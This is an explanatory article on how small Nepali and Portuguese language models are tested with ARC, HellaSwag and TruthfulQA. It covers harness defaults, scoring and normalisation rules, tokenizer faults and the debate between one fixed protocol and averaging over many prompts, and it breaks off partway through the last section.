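# Few-shot testing of small non-English language models on commonsense, science and truthfulness

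## What is tested and why small non-English models are a special case

A language model is a computer program that estimates how likely one piece of text is to follow another. It works on tokens, units of text that are often shorter than a word, and its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model with up to about 4 billion parameters is small by current standards. University groups and start-ups can afford to build models of this size from scratch for languages that get little attention elsewhere, such as Nepali and Brazilian Portuguese.

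Builders of a small non-English model need to know whether it has learned anything besides how to produce fluent sentences. They usually check this with few-shot testing, in which a few solved questions precede a new one and the test records the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. Most of the questions are translated into the model's language from three English collections: ARC for school science, HellaSwag for commonsense, and TruthfulQA for popular falsehoods.

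### Base models and solved examples

A language model is first trained to predict the next token in large amounts of ordinary text, which produces a base model. Developers who want a chatbot then train it on sample requests and replies, which produces an instruction-tuned model. *EuroLLM-9B* (Martins, Alves and colleagues, 2025) describes both stages for a 9-billion-parameter model of European languages, which was trained on about 4 trillion tokens of text and then on 1.95 million example instructions. Instruction tuning can raise some test scores and lower others. In this model, it lowered the average ARC score across the official EU languages from 66.5% to 60.7% and raised the average TruthfulQA score from 51.8% to 54.0%. A base model is therefore best compared with other base models.

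A base model only continues text, so telling it what to do works badly. After a bare exam question, a likely continuation is another question, as in an exam paper. Solved examples get around this. In a science test, the prompt might begin "Question: What does the Earth's core consist of? Answer: iron", followed by a new question and a second "Answer:" with nothing after it. The most likely continuation is now an answer. Each solved example is called a shot, so a 5-shot prompt has five. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) popularized the method by testing GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, with all tasks and examples given as text and no changes to its parameters.

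Solved examples do not always show a small model what task to do. In *Arkios*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) built an English-Nepali model with 1.04 billion parameters and gave the base version five examples before asking it to translate English passages into Nepali. Only 8% of the outputs were in Nepali script, and the model often continued in English instead. The instruction-tuned version, given a plain request and no examples, produced Nepali script 58% of the time. Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem because the tester supplies the possible answers and compares their probabilities. Tasks that require free writing, mathematics or code also tend to give less useful signal for small base models, which is another reason to prefer multiple-choice tests, according to *OLMES*, a proposed standard for them (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024).

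### ARC, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA

Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, collected 7,787 science questions that examiners had written for pupils aged about 8 to 13. Nearly all have four options and a few have three or five, so the chance level, the accuracy expected from guessing, is about 25%. Clark and colleagues divided the questions into a Challenge Set of 2,590, which two simple programs both answered incorrectly, and an Easy Set of the other 5,197. One program searched a web corpus of 50 billion tokens for a sentence that matched the question together with one of the options. The other paired phrases from the question with phrases from each option and measured how much more often each pair occurs close together than it would if the phrases were independent, log[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]. It picked the option with the highest average.

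"Which property of air does a barometer measure?" is an Easy question because "barometer" and "pressure" often appear together on the web. "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?" is a Challenge question. The answer is luster, but "mineral" appears near "hardness", a wrong option, far more often than chance would predict. In 2018, the best baseline scored 61% on the Easy Set, while no system did significantly better than guessing on the Challenge Set.

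Because of this sorting, a small model that has learned little beyond which words go together should do fairly well on Easy questions and may even tend to choose the wrong option on Challenge ones. With ten shots each, Arkios scores 73.5% on the English Easy Set and 41.6% on the Challenge Set. This gap makes a score labelled just "ARC" hard to interpret. Martins and colleagues, for example, list both sets among their tests but report a single ARC column.

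In HellaSwag, a model must choose the most plausible of four continuations of a short description. In one item, a bearded man talks to the camera and pulls faces, and in the correct ending he "then holds up a razor and begins shaving his face". In one of the wrong endings he eats on a ladder while still speaking, and another mentions a flute. Guessing again gives 25%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) made 70,000 such items for *HellaSwag*, 25,000 from video captions and 45,000 from the how-to site WikiHow. They set aside about 10,000 for validation and another 10,000 for testing.

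The wrong endings are machine-written, and they read oddly because of how Zellers and colleagues selected them. BERT, a Google model from 2018, had soon scored 86.7% on an earlier test of the same kind. It still scored 74.8% when it was given the endings without the descriptions, so it was mostly recognising computer-generated prose. For HellaSwag, the team therefore had one model generate endings, trained BERT to tell real endings from generated ones, replaced the generated endings that BERT caught easily, and repeated the process. Human workers then removed generated endings that seemed realistic. People scored 95.6% on the finished test and the best model scored 47.3%. Extrapolating from the models of the day, Zellers and colleagues estimated that reaching human-level performance would take more than 100,000 years of computing on a single graphics processor (GPU), unless the methods improved.

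Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) introduced TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions in 38 categories that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Among the models they tested, the largest were generally the least truthful.

### Where 25, 10 and 0 come from

Reports on non-English models often use the same settings: 25 shots for ARC, 10 for HellaSwag and 0 for TruthfulQA. These settings come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started in 2023. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the company started it because one of its teams had tried to reproduce published results and found scores without code, most of them from prompts or set-ups chosen to show the model at its best. The leaderboard tested every model on the same questions in the same order. According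 to Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, it was a wrapper around the non-profit EleutherAI's evaluation harness, which is software that builds the prompts, queries the model and computes the scores in a uniform way for many tests.

The 0 for TruthfulQA is misleading because the harness always puts six examples in front of each question, even when the tester asks for none, according to a note that Clémentine, a contributor at Hugging Face, added to the leaderboard's description. Someone who runs the test with no examples is therefore running a different test under the same label. Gu and colleagues complain that the reasons for choices like the 25 and the 10 often go undocumented, and they cite analyses in which going beyond five examples generally made no meaningful difference.

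The settings still spread to tests in other languages. Martins and colleagues state that they follow the specifications of the leaderboard's first version for these tests, and the column headings in their tables list 25, 10 and 0 shots for the translated questions. *Manacá-1B* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) tested a Brazilian-Portuguese base model of 1.72 billion parameters with 25 shots on ARC-Challenge and 10 on HellaSwag, and left out TruthfulQA. It used the same protocol as Tucano, an earlier family of Portuguese models, which let the researchers check their set-up against Tucano's published figures. They measured 29.7% for Tucano-1b1 on ARC-Challenge, against a published 30.4%. The convention is hard to abandon because it allows such checks, whether or not 25 is a good number of shots.

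By then the leaderboard was gone. Hugging Face replaced all of its tests in June 2024 because models had reached human level on ARC and HellaSwag and some developers had included TruthfulQA in their training data. It now lists the ranking, which covers more than 11,000 models, among its archived projects. Gu and colleagues measured Llama3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, at 93.7% on the Challenge Set, which every system had failed six years earlier. These tests have long been too easy for leading models and are now used mainly to develop small base models, whose scores can still improve. For example, to choose the mix of languages and code for one phase of training, Martins and colleagues tried three mixtures on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, using 80 billion tokens of each. They compared the scores on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects) and used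 the winning mixture for the 9-billion-parameter model.

### Small models in languages other than English

Tests like these have to show differences between models, but they sometimes barely do when the models are small and non-English. Menezes and colleagues tested ten models with the same set-up. The table gives the accuracy of eight of them on the Portuguese versions of the tests, in per cent.

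| Model | Parameters (billions) | ARC-Challenge, 25-shot | HellaSwag, 10-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | about 25 | 25 |
| Tucano-160m | 0.16 | 25.0 | 33.6 |
| Tucano-630m | 0.63 | 27.5 | 40.0 |
| Tucano-1b1 | 1.10 | 29.7 | 44.2 |
| GlórIA-1b3 | 1.30 | 24.4 | 25.8 |
| mGPT-1b3 | 1.30 | 23.9 | 25.4 |
| Manacá-1B | 1.72 | 27.2 | 41.6 |
| Tucano-2b4 | 2.40 | 30.9 | 48.6 |
| Sabiá-7B | 7.00 | 46.7 | 64.6 |

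The English test portion of ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions, so a model that guesses will score between about 22.5% and 27.5% on it 95% of the time. Manacá-1B scores within that range. Menezes and colleagues go further and report no significant difference between any two models below 2 billion parameters. That claim seems too strong, because their published significance tests compare only Manacá-1B with each of the others, and the 5.7-point gap between Tucano-1b1 and mGPT-1b3 is about three standard errors, more than chance would normally produce. ARC-Challenge therefore provides some information about models of this size, but very little.

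HellaSwag separates the models much better, but two of them score at chance there too. One of the two, GlórIA-1b3, has clearly learned some Portuguese, since it slightly outscores Tucano-2b4, 35.3% to 34.4%, at predicting the last word of Portuguese passages. A chance-level score on HellaSwag is therefore poor evidence that a model has failed to learn the language. The questions are also machine-translated, so a low score may reflect a bad translation rather than a bad model.

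Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, add a difficulty that English-language developers rarely meet. Regmi and colleagues found that the splitting rule many tokenizers inherit from GPT-2 matches letters but not the combining marks that Nepali uses for vowels, so it breaks Nepali words at every vowel sign. A one-line fix cut the number of tokens per word by a factor of 2.5, and their finished tokenizer uses 1.69 tokens per word. An ARC-Easy question and its answer average 23 words in English. If the Nepali versions are about as long, the examples in a 25-shot prompt take roughly 1,000 tokens with the repaired rule and 2,400 with the old one. The second figure exceeds the 2,048-token limit that Gu and colleagues set for every input.

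Errors introduced after training can also make a model look weaker than it is. The tokenizer of Manacá-1B turns all text into lower case, but when Menezes and colleagues converted the model to the format that standard harnesses require, the conversion silently dropped that step. Every capitalised word then reached the model in fragments that had never occurred in its training, and accuracy on last-word prediction was 25.0% instead of 45.3%.

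Some of these models really are weak, because there is so little text to train them on. Regmi and colleagues found 4.18 billion distinct tokens of Nepali, compared with 342 billion of English. Manacá-1B made two passes through a corpus of about 20 billion tokens, whereas the Tucano models had hundreds of billions. Menezes and colleagues attribute Manacá-1B's lower HellaSwag score to this difference. They are probably right, but they have left the experiment that would settle it, training the same model on more text, for future work.

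Teams building these models also tend to have small budgets. Manacá-1B and Arkios each have three authors. Manacá-1B was trained on two 24-gigabyte GPUs, and Arkios was trained for 79 hours on a single eight-GPU machine at a cost of about $2,500. EuroLLM-9B, by contrast, used 400 GPUs of a supercomputer. A team with little money has a strong incentive to copy competitors' scores from the literature instead of running the rival models itself, and a difference in set-up can then be mistaken for a difference in ability. As a rough guide, Regmi and colleagues compare Arkios's 41.6% on English ARC-Challenge with published scores of 30% for TinyLlama-1.1B and 31% for OLMo-1B. Gu and colleagues measured those same two models at 38.1% and 38.6%, using five shots and a different adjustment of the raw probabilities. Neither comparison is like for like, but Arkios's lead is more than ten points with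 the first set of scores and only about three with the second.

Researchers disagree about the remedy. Gu and colleagues want everyone to use one fully documented protocol. Others regard any single prompt as arbitrary and would average each score over many prompts. A third group keeps only the tests on which small models improve steadily and measurably as they train. For languages other than English, there is also a case for replacing translated tests with native ones, written in the target language. Menezes and colleagues relied mostly on translations, but they call the native Brazilian tests essential for full comparability with other Portuguese work.

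## How a question becomes a score

Menezes and colleagues produced their ARC and HellaSwag scores with EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, which also ran the Open LLM Leaderboard. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), written by the program's maintainers, describes it as a way to run any test on any model reproducibly. Users choose the tests, but the maintainers set defaults for how each test runs. Where practice varies, the defaults follow whatever the people who train language models agree on. If there is no such agreement, they follow a clear official version of the test, then any agreement among people who evaluate models, and finally the developers' own preference among the common versions. Biderman and colleagues put trainers first partly because trainers' habits are harder to change. A default is therefore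 a convention that may or may not measure ability better than the alternatives.

Multiple-choice tests are popular because free answers are hard to mark. "Iron", "mostly iron" and "an alloy of iron and nickel" would all be acceptable answers to a question about the Earth's core. Biderman and colleagues point out that the best software for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing is a language model, which is also what is being tested. Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem by fixing the possible answers in advance.

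### From task file to prompt

Gu and colleagues illustrate their standard with a question from ARC's Easy Set: "Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?" The options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz.

To run such a question, the harness needs a task file, a short text file of settings. CloverLM's *arc_challenge.yaml*, published with the model on Hugging Face, is a 672-byte variant for the Challenge Set. It lists the dataset and its training, validation and test portions, and contains the prompt template, the fixed wording into which each question goes. It also specifies where to find the options and the correct answer in each row of the dataset, and which kinds of accuracy to compute. A file for the Easy Set would need little more than a different dataset name.

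The template in this file consists of the word "Question:", the question itself, a line break and the word "Answer:". It leaves out the options, so the prompt for the Earth's core question refers to "the following materials" but lists none. The question was written for an exam, where the options would follow it.

For a few-shot test, the harness puts solved examples before the test question, in the same layout and with a blank line after each. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Task Configuration Reference*, it draws the examples at random unless the task file specifies the first few or supplies a fixed list. They normally come from the training portion, which keeps test questions out of the examples. The lm-evaluation-harness tutorial *Your First Task* recommends printing a few finished prompts before a full run. This is especially useful after translating a template, because the harness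 will still run with a misplaced space or a missing line break.

### Log-likelihood

The harness now has a prompt ending in "Answer:" and four possible continuations. It sends the model four requests, each pairing the prompt with one continuation. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Concepts & Architecture*, each request returns the continuation's log-likelihood and a yes-or-no value showing whether the model would have written exactly that text by always choosing its most likely next token.

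A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one calculated with the prompt and the earlier part of the answer in place. Such products quickly become tiny, so software adds logarithms instead. For a prompt q and an answer a that consists of the tokens a₁, a₂, …, aₘ:

log P(a | q) = log p(a₁ | q) + log p(a₂ | q, a₁) + … + log p(aₘ | q, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

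This sum is the log-likelihood. It is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means a more probable answer. With natural logarithms, −4.0 corresponds to a probability of 1.8% and −9.0 to about 0.01%.

The calculation takes little compute because one run of the model produces a prediction at every position in a text. As Biderman and colleagues describe it, the harness joins the tokens of the prompt to those of the answer and drops the last one, since nothing after it needs predicting. It runs the model on the result and keeps the last m predictions, one for each token of the answer. It then adds up the log probabilities that these predictions assign to the answer's tokens. Four options need at most four runs. A single-token option needs no run of its own, because the prediction at the end of the prompt already includes its probability.

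The simplest rule is to take the option with the highest log-likelihood as the model's answer, even if the model is unlikely to write it. If the correct answer is "iron" and the model gives it a probability of 2% and the other three options less, the model gets the question right. This helps small base models, which often fail to keep to a format. However, the score measures how a model ranks four given texts and is weak evidence of what it would write. Biderman and colleagues cite research in which ranking options and generating answers give different results.

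Gu and colleagues note that the type of GPU and the number of questions processed at once slightly alter the arithmetic, which can reverse a near-tie.

Each question then scores 1 if the top option is correct and 0 if it is not, and accuracy is the average of these scores. lm-evaluation-harness' *Metrics*, which reproduces the program's code, gives the standard error of an average as the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. This is 1.3 percentage points for a model that scores 30% on the 1,172 questions of ARC-Challenge, and 0.5 points for one that scores 44% on HellaSwag's roughly 10,000 validation items. The smaller standard error is one reason HellaSwag separates small models better.

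The standard error estimates how much the score would vary if the test had contained other questions of the same kind. It does not cover changes to the template, the solved examples or the scoring rule, each of which can move a score by more than 1.3 points.

### Two ways to pose the same question

The prompt described so far uses the cloze formulation, which scores each answer as a continuation of the question and never shows the options together. In the multiple-choice formulation, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the score depends on the letter. The table shows the question about the Earth's core in both formulations.

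| | Cloze | Multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question, then "Answer:" | The question, a line for each option ("A. basalt", "B. iron", "C. magma", "D. quartz"), then "Answer:" |
| Continuations compared | basalt, iron, magma, quartz | A, B, C, D |
| Correct continuation | iron | B |
| Solved examples end in | the text of an answer | a letter |

To answer correctly in the cloze version, a model has to give "iron" a high probability after the question. In the multiple-choice version, it has to connect the content of an option to its letter and then predict the letter, which many small base models cannot do.

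The cloze formulation cannot reliably score an option such as "none of the above", which makes sense only when the other options are visible. The option's log-likelihood does not indicate whether it is correct, and no adjustment can fix this. The multiple-choice formulation handles such options and is also simpler to score, because the four letters are normally one token each and none has an advantage from being short.

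HellaSwag suits the cloze formulation better than ARC does because its items are unfinished descriptions. Gu and colleagues drop the words "Question:" and "Answer:" for it and score each ending as a continuation of the text, which is close to what a base model does in training.

A third version lists the options but scores their full text instead of the letters. Gu and colleagues report that its scores usually fall between those of the other two, and they leave it out of their standard because few others use it.

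lm-evaluation-harness' *Prompt Formats* includes both main formulations among the built-in layouts, and a user can switch between them by adding a word to the name of the test. The switch is convenient, but it also means that "ARC-Challenge, 25-shot" does not identify a test unless the formulation is given too.

### Correcting for length and for familiar words

In the cloze formulation, the raw log-likelihood favours short answers. Every further token adds another negative number to the sum, so a correct answer of eight words can easily lose to a wrong answer of one. The remedy is normalisation, an adjustment for an answer's length or for how common the answer is in itself. EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* and Gu and colleagues both describe four rules:

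- **None:** log P(a | q)
- **Per token:** log P(a | q) / number of tokens in a
- **Per character:** log P(a | q) / number of characters in a
- **Pointwise mutual information:** log [P(a | q) / P(a | u)], where u is a prompt without the question, such as the bare word "Answer:"

The last rule measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer. One of the two programs used to sort ARC into Easy and Challenge questions calculated the same quantity, but from counts of phrases rather than a language model's probabilities.

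The rules can lead to different answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose the Earth's core question, in Portuguese, has the options "ferro" (iron) and "rocha derretida" (molten rock). "Ferro" has 5 characters and is 1 token. "Rocha derretida" has 15 characters, including the space, and is 4 tokens. Their log-likelihoods are −4.0 and −9.0 after the question, and −7.0 and −10.5 without it.

| Rule (invented numbers) | "ferro" | "rocha derretida" | Chosen answer |
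|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4.0 | −9.0 | ferro |
| Per token | −4.0 / 1 = −4.0 | −9.0 / 4 = −2.25 | rocha derretida |
| Per character | −4.0 / 5 = −0.80 | −9.0 / 15 = −0.60 | rocha derretida |
| Mutual information | −4.0 + 7.0 = 3.0 | −9.0 + 10.5 = 1.5 | ferro |

Every row uses the same model and the same probabilities, but the answer is right under two rules and wrong under the other two. The mutual-information rule chooses "ferro" because the question makes that word about 20 times as likely (e³), and "rocha derretida" only about 4.5 times as likely. The length rules choose "rocha derretida" because the later tokens of a long phrase are often easy to predict from the earlier ones, which improves the average.

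The mutual-information rule is meant for answers with unusual wording. Gu and colleagues give the example of "Whirlpool bath", which is a less likely phrase than "Bathtub" whatever the question. They cite Holtzman and colleagues (2021), who studied how a model's probability is split among different wordings of the same idea. A model may give a high probability to the idea of a bath but divide it among "bathtub", "tub", "bath" and other wordings, when only one of them is an option. The rule makes up for some of this by dividing the answer's probability by its probability without the question. This requires an extra run of the model for each answer.

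Definitions of length also differ. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Scoring & Metrics*, the harness reports two accuracies by default for multiple-choice tests: "acc", which is unadjusted, and "acc_norm", which is adjusted for length. Both EleutherAI and Biderman and colleagues define "acc_norm" as dividing by bytes, the units in which computers store text, but the code in lm-evaluation-harness divides by characters and has a separate measure for bytes. The difference hardly matters in English, where nearly every character takes one byte, but an accented letter in Portuguese takes two. "Sim" (yes) and "não" (no) both have three characters, but "não" has four bytes, so if the two words are equally probable, the byte rule picks "não". Anyone comparing an old "acc_norm" with a new one in a language with many accents should check which version of the code produced each.

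### Which rule works best

Gu and colleagues tested all four rules in English on 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using five solved examples. The table shows for how many models each rule gave the highest accuracy. It omits a tenth test, WinoGrande, where the rule has no effect because the answers are identical and only the prompts differ.

| Test | None | Per token | Per character | Mutual information |
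|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| ARC-Easy | 1 | 1 | 13 | 0 |
| HellaSwag | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 0 | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 7 | 0 | 7 | 1 |

The per-character rule was best in 72 of the 135 cases and mutual information in 43. Gu and colleagues chose one rule per test: mutual information for ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, no adjustment for BoolQ and WinoGrande, and the per-character rule for the rest. They used the per-character rule on MMLU because the two leading rules were about equally good and mutual information takes more computation. They rejected the per-character rule for BoolQ since its only effect there is to favor "yes" over "no" for having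 one more letter. For each model, the chosen rule was on average at most 1.1 points below the best one.

"Best" here means the highest accuracy on the test itself, which assumes that the highest-scoring rule is also the most faithful. BoolQ shows that this assumption can fail. It is more plausible for HellaSwag, where every model scored highest with the per-character rule, slightly lower with the per-token rule and much lower with no adjustment. TinyLlama-1.1B, for example, scored 60.8% per character, 59.7% per token and 46.9% with no adjustment.

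The opposite results on the two halves of ARC are harder to explain. Mutual information was the best rule for ten models on the Challenge Set and the worst for all 15 on the Easy Set. Gu and colleagues say that answers in ARC-Challenge tend to contain unexpected words, but the Easy Set comes from the same kind of exam. Perhaps the correct answer to an Easy question is often the more familiar phrase, so a rule that discounts familiarity loses useful information. The comparison does not include a test of this explanation on the two sets.

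For small models, the choice of scoring rule on ARC-Challenge matters more than the averages suggest. Switching from character normalization to mutual information raised Pythia-1B from 28.4% to 31.4%, OLMo-1B from 34.4% to 38.6% and TinyLlama-1.1B from 34.1% to 38.1%, but lowered Llama3-8B from 58.4% to 57.1%. The change of rule alone therefore narrowed the gap between TinyLlama and Llama3-8B from 24.3 points to 19.0.

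Regmi and colleagues quoted scores of 30% for TinyLlama and 31% for OLMo-1B. The scoring rule may also explain most of the gap between those scores and these mutual-information scores. With no adjustment, Gu and colleagues measured 31.5% for TinyLlama and 32.9% for OLMo-1B, within two points of the quoted figures.

Portuguese evaluations usually score answers with a length rule. Menezes and colleagues used one for both ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag to match the Tucano scores. If the English pattern holds in Portuguese, this rule suits HellaSwag but scores models of about a billion parameters a few points lower on ARC-Challenge than mutual information would. No one appears to have repeated the 15-model comparison on translated tests, where longer and clumsier answers might favour a different rule.

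### What the tokenizer does to a score

EleutherAI left the per-token rule out of its harness because the rule depends on the tokenizer. In the invented example, suppose a second model gives both answers the same probabilities as the first, but its tokenizer cuts "rocha derretida" into two tokens instead of four. The per-token score of that answer falls from −2.25 to −4.5, which is below the −4.0 of "ferro", so the model now gets the question right. The change doesn't affect any other rule in the table.

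Gu and colleagues reject this objection. They argue that the adjustment only ranks the options for one model, and that the tokenizer never changes within a model. But people compare accuracies between models, even if nobody compares per-token scores directly. In the example, two models with identical probabilities end up with different accuracies, so EleutherAI's argument is stronger in principle. In practice, the effect in English looks small. Averaged over the 15 models, the per-token rule gave 46.4% on ARC-Challenge and 73.0% on HellaSwag, compared with 47.3% and 74.5% for the per-character rule. The risk is greater in languages where some tokenizers have a good vocabulary and others break words into fragments, because a technical term might be one token in one model and six in another.

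The same unevenness affects how many examples fit into a prompt, as with Nepali. A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. Suppose one tokenizer needs 1.5 tokens per Portuguese word and another needs 2.3. If the translated questions are as long as the English ones, about 23 words with the answer, 25 solved examples take roughly 860 tokens with the first tokenizer and 1,320 with the second, not counting the template. Both fit easily into the 4,096-token window of Manacá-1B. In a 1,024-token window, only about 18 examples and the new question fit with the second tokenizer. If the software cuts off the beginning of the prompt to make it fit, the result will still be labelled "25-shot", even though the model saw fewer than 25 complete examples.

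Spaces also matter, because most tokenizers treat a word with a space in front of it as a different token from the same word without one. If a prompt ended in "Answer:" and a space, the model would have to continue with "iron" without its own space, a sequence that is rare in its training data. The harness therefore attaches the space to the answer, and its documentation warns template writers not to add their own. In the multiple-choice formulation, Gu and colleagues similarly put a space before each letter in the list of options, so that the "B" beside "iron" is the same token as the "B" after "Answer:".

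Such effects can also arise in tests where the model writes the answer itself. CALAME-PT asks for the last word of a Portuguese passage, and Menezes and colleagues scored it with their own program. Their results for the four Tucano models were within a point of the published ones. But GlórIA-1b3 scored 60.4%, compared with the published 52.8%, and mGPT-1b3 scored 55.6%, compared with 47.1%. Both models have byte-level tokenizers, and Menezes and colleagues believe that how they match the last word favours such tokenizers. They report no experiment to confirm this, but they treat the two scores as inflated.

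### The lost normaliser in Manacá-1B

The harness sends text to a model, gets back text or probabilities, and treats the model and its tokenizer as a single system. This makes new models easy to add, but it also means the harness cannot detect a faulty tokenizer, a problem Menezes and colleagues encountered.

Before splitting a text into tokens, Manacá-1B's tokenizer converts variant forms of characters to a standard form and capitals to lower case, so the model was trained on text without capital letters. This step, called a normaliser, is unrelated to the normalisation of scores. The researchers took its design from LLM-jp, a Japanese project whose training recipe they followed. The tokenizer represents characters outside its vocabulary of 64,000 tokens byte by byte.

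Menezes and colleagues had to convert the model to Hugging Face's format to use the harness. The conversion dropped the normaliser without an error message. Lower-case text was still tokenised correctly, but the fallback now turned every capital letter into byte tokens that were new to the model.

The damage showed on LAMBADA-PT, a translated test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The test uses the yes-or-no value that comes with each log-likelihood, so a passage counts as correct only if the model would have written the right word. With the faulty tokenizer, Manacá-1B scored 25.0%, which is poor but believable for a small model, since Tucano-160m scores 25.6%. Someone who saw only the accuracy would have concluded that the training had gone badly.

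Menezes and colleagues found the fault through a routine three-part check of the conversion. They first confirmed that every block of the model's parameters was in the new file. Then they had the converted model continue a few Portuguese prompts to check that its text was grammatical. Only the third step compared the original tokenizer with the converted one. They ran five Portuguese sentences, deliberately including capitals, through both and compared the token numbers one by one. The results differed for all five sentences, and every mismatch was in a capitalised word or a name.

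The fix restored the missing step in the tokenizer's settings file, so that the tokenizer again standardised characters and then converted them to lower case. All five sentences then matched, and accuracy on LAMBADA-PT rose to 45.3% with no change to the model's parameters.

Perplexity in the same test revealed the fault, so Menezes and colleagues overstate when they call it invisible in aggregate measures. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and a model that considered all 64,000 tokens equally likely would have a perplexity of 64,000 per token. The researchers report a value near one million with the faulty tokenizer and 17.3 with the repaired one. A model that predicts tokens worse than blind guessing almost certainly has a technical fault. Accuracy hides this because it cannot fall below zero, and a weak model and a broken one can have the same score.

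Reproducing published results would not have revealed the problem. Menezes and colleagues reproduced several scores of the Tucano models, which tested the harness and the questions, but the fault was in their own model, for which no earlier scores existed. The conversion posed a second risk of the same kind. The standard conversion program discards parameters called biases, which Manacá-1B has but most similar models lack. A model converted that way loads normally and writes fluent text, but its predictions are slightly wrong. Menezes and colleagues wrote their own converter to keep the biases, but they did not compare the numerical predictions of the original and converted models on the same text, the check most likely to expose any remaining error.

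## Whether to fix one prompt or average over many

Even with the same harness and sound tokenizers, two teams can publish different scores for one model if they choose different templates, solved examples or scoring rules. To address this, all teams can use the same choices, or they can run each test with many prompts that mean the same thing and report the average or the spread of the scores.

### One protocol for everyone

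Gu and colleagues begin their case for OLMES with the scores that different sources had published for the same models on ARC-Challenge. The table shows some of these scores, in per cent, for three Meta models with 7, 13 and 8 billion parameters. The last row gives the scores under OLMES.

| Source of the scores | Shots | Formulation | Normalisation | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
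| Open LLM Leaderboard | 25 | cloze | per character | 53.1 | 59.4 | 60.2 |
| Llama 2 paper | 0 | cloze | per character | 45.9 | 49.4 | – |
| Mistral 7B paper | 0 | probably cloze | unclear | 43.2 | 48.8 | – |
| Llama 3 model card | 25 | multiple-choice | none | 53.7 | 67.6 | 78.6 |
| OLMES | 5 | the better of the two | depends on formulation | 54.2 | 67.3 | 79.3 |

The published scores for Llama2-13B range from 48.8% to 67.6%. Comparisons between models are no more reliable. Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B are less than a point apart on the leaderboard but 11 points apart on Meta's model card, although both sources describe their test as 25-shot ARC-Challenge.

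OLMES removes these differences with a few rules:

- Use a test's official test portion if its answers are public, and otherwise the validation portion. If it has more than 1,500 questions, draw 1,000 with a fixed random seed, so that everyone gets the same ones.
- Write "Question:" before each question and "Answer:" after it, with set exceptions for tests that these words don't fit.
- Show the same five solved examples to every model.
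- Use the normalisation chosen for that test.
- Run both formulations and report the higher score.

Gu and colleagues picked the solved examples by hand, reading each training portion from the beginning in batches of ten. They wanted clear questions and a balanced set of answers, because a random draw can include a faulty question or produce four examples answered A and one answered B. They published all the prompts and code, so a new OLMES score is directly comparable with every earlier one.

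EleutherAI's harness also comes with defaults, but users can change any of them. Biderman and colleagues base the defaults on how developers usually test their models, partly because those habits are hard to change. They give three other reasons. First, many developers never release their models in the form they tested, so others can compare results only by copying the developers' settings. Second, developers see new models first and tend to notice which ways of testing them are productive. Third, developers have so much influence that many users will copy them anyway. Only the second reason is about measuring well, and it is weak here because habits that suit the newest large models may not suit a Nepali model with a billion parameters.

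Biderman and colleagues make a stronger case for publishing code and prompts. They argue that some details get lost when each team rebuilds a benchmark from another team's description. Many papers refer readers to the GPT-3 paper for their method, but that paper describes how answer options were scored only in an appendix, which doesn't include several adjustments that later became common. Biderman and colleagues ask teams to publish their exact code and full prompts, and to state how much they experimented with prompts and on which models. Users of the harness can provide most of this with one task file and a version number. A team that has translated a template has all the more reason to publish the file, since nobody else can guess its wording.

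A fixed protocol is most useful when two models differ in only one respect. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) compared an old tokenizer with a new one by training a 1-billion-parameter model with each on 100 billion tokens. The OLMES average in the cloze formulation rose from 59.8% to 60.6%. Because the prompts were fixed, they could not have caused this gain, though it is small enough that chance variation between training runs could have.

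### One prompt as one draw from many

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested whether rewording the instruction changes how models rank. They took 25 tasks from two English collections. LMentry has simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, and BIG-bench Hard has harder reasoning tasks. GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote the instructions, and a human checker removed the 10% to 16% of rewrites that were wrong. This left about 240 wordings per LMentry task and 175 per BIG-bench Hard task. The team ran up to 16 instruction-tuned models, with 80 million to 15 billion parameters, on 100 questions under every wording. They checked the results on 14 more tasks with human-written instructions.

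They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every wording ranks the models in the same order and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on the LMentry tasks and between 0.63 and 0.87 on the harder ones. On one of the harder tasks, one model came first of 11 with one wording and ninth with another. For 15 of the 25 tasks, they also found two wordings that ranked most pairs of models in opposite orders. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because 175 wordings form more than 15,000 pairs and a score from 100 questions has a standard error of up to five points.

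Mizrahi and colleagues conclude that the right summary depends on who needs it, and propose these measures:

- **Maximum performance (MaxP):** the score with the model's best wording, for a developer who will build one fixed prompt into a product.
- **Average performance (AvgP):** the mean over all wordings, for people who develop models and want to report how good they are.
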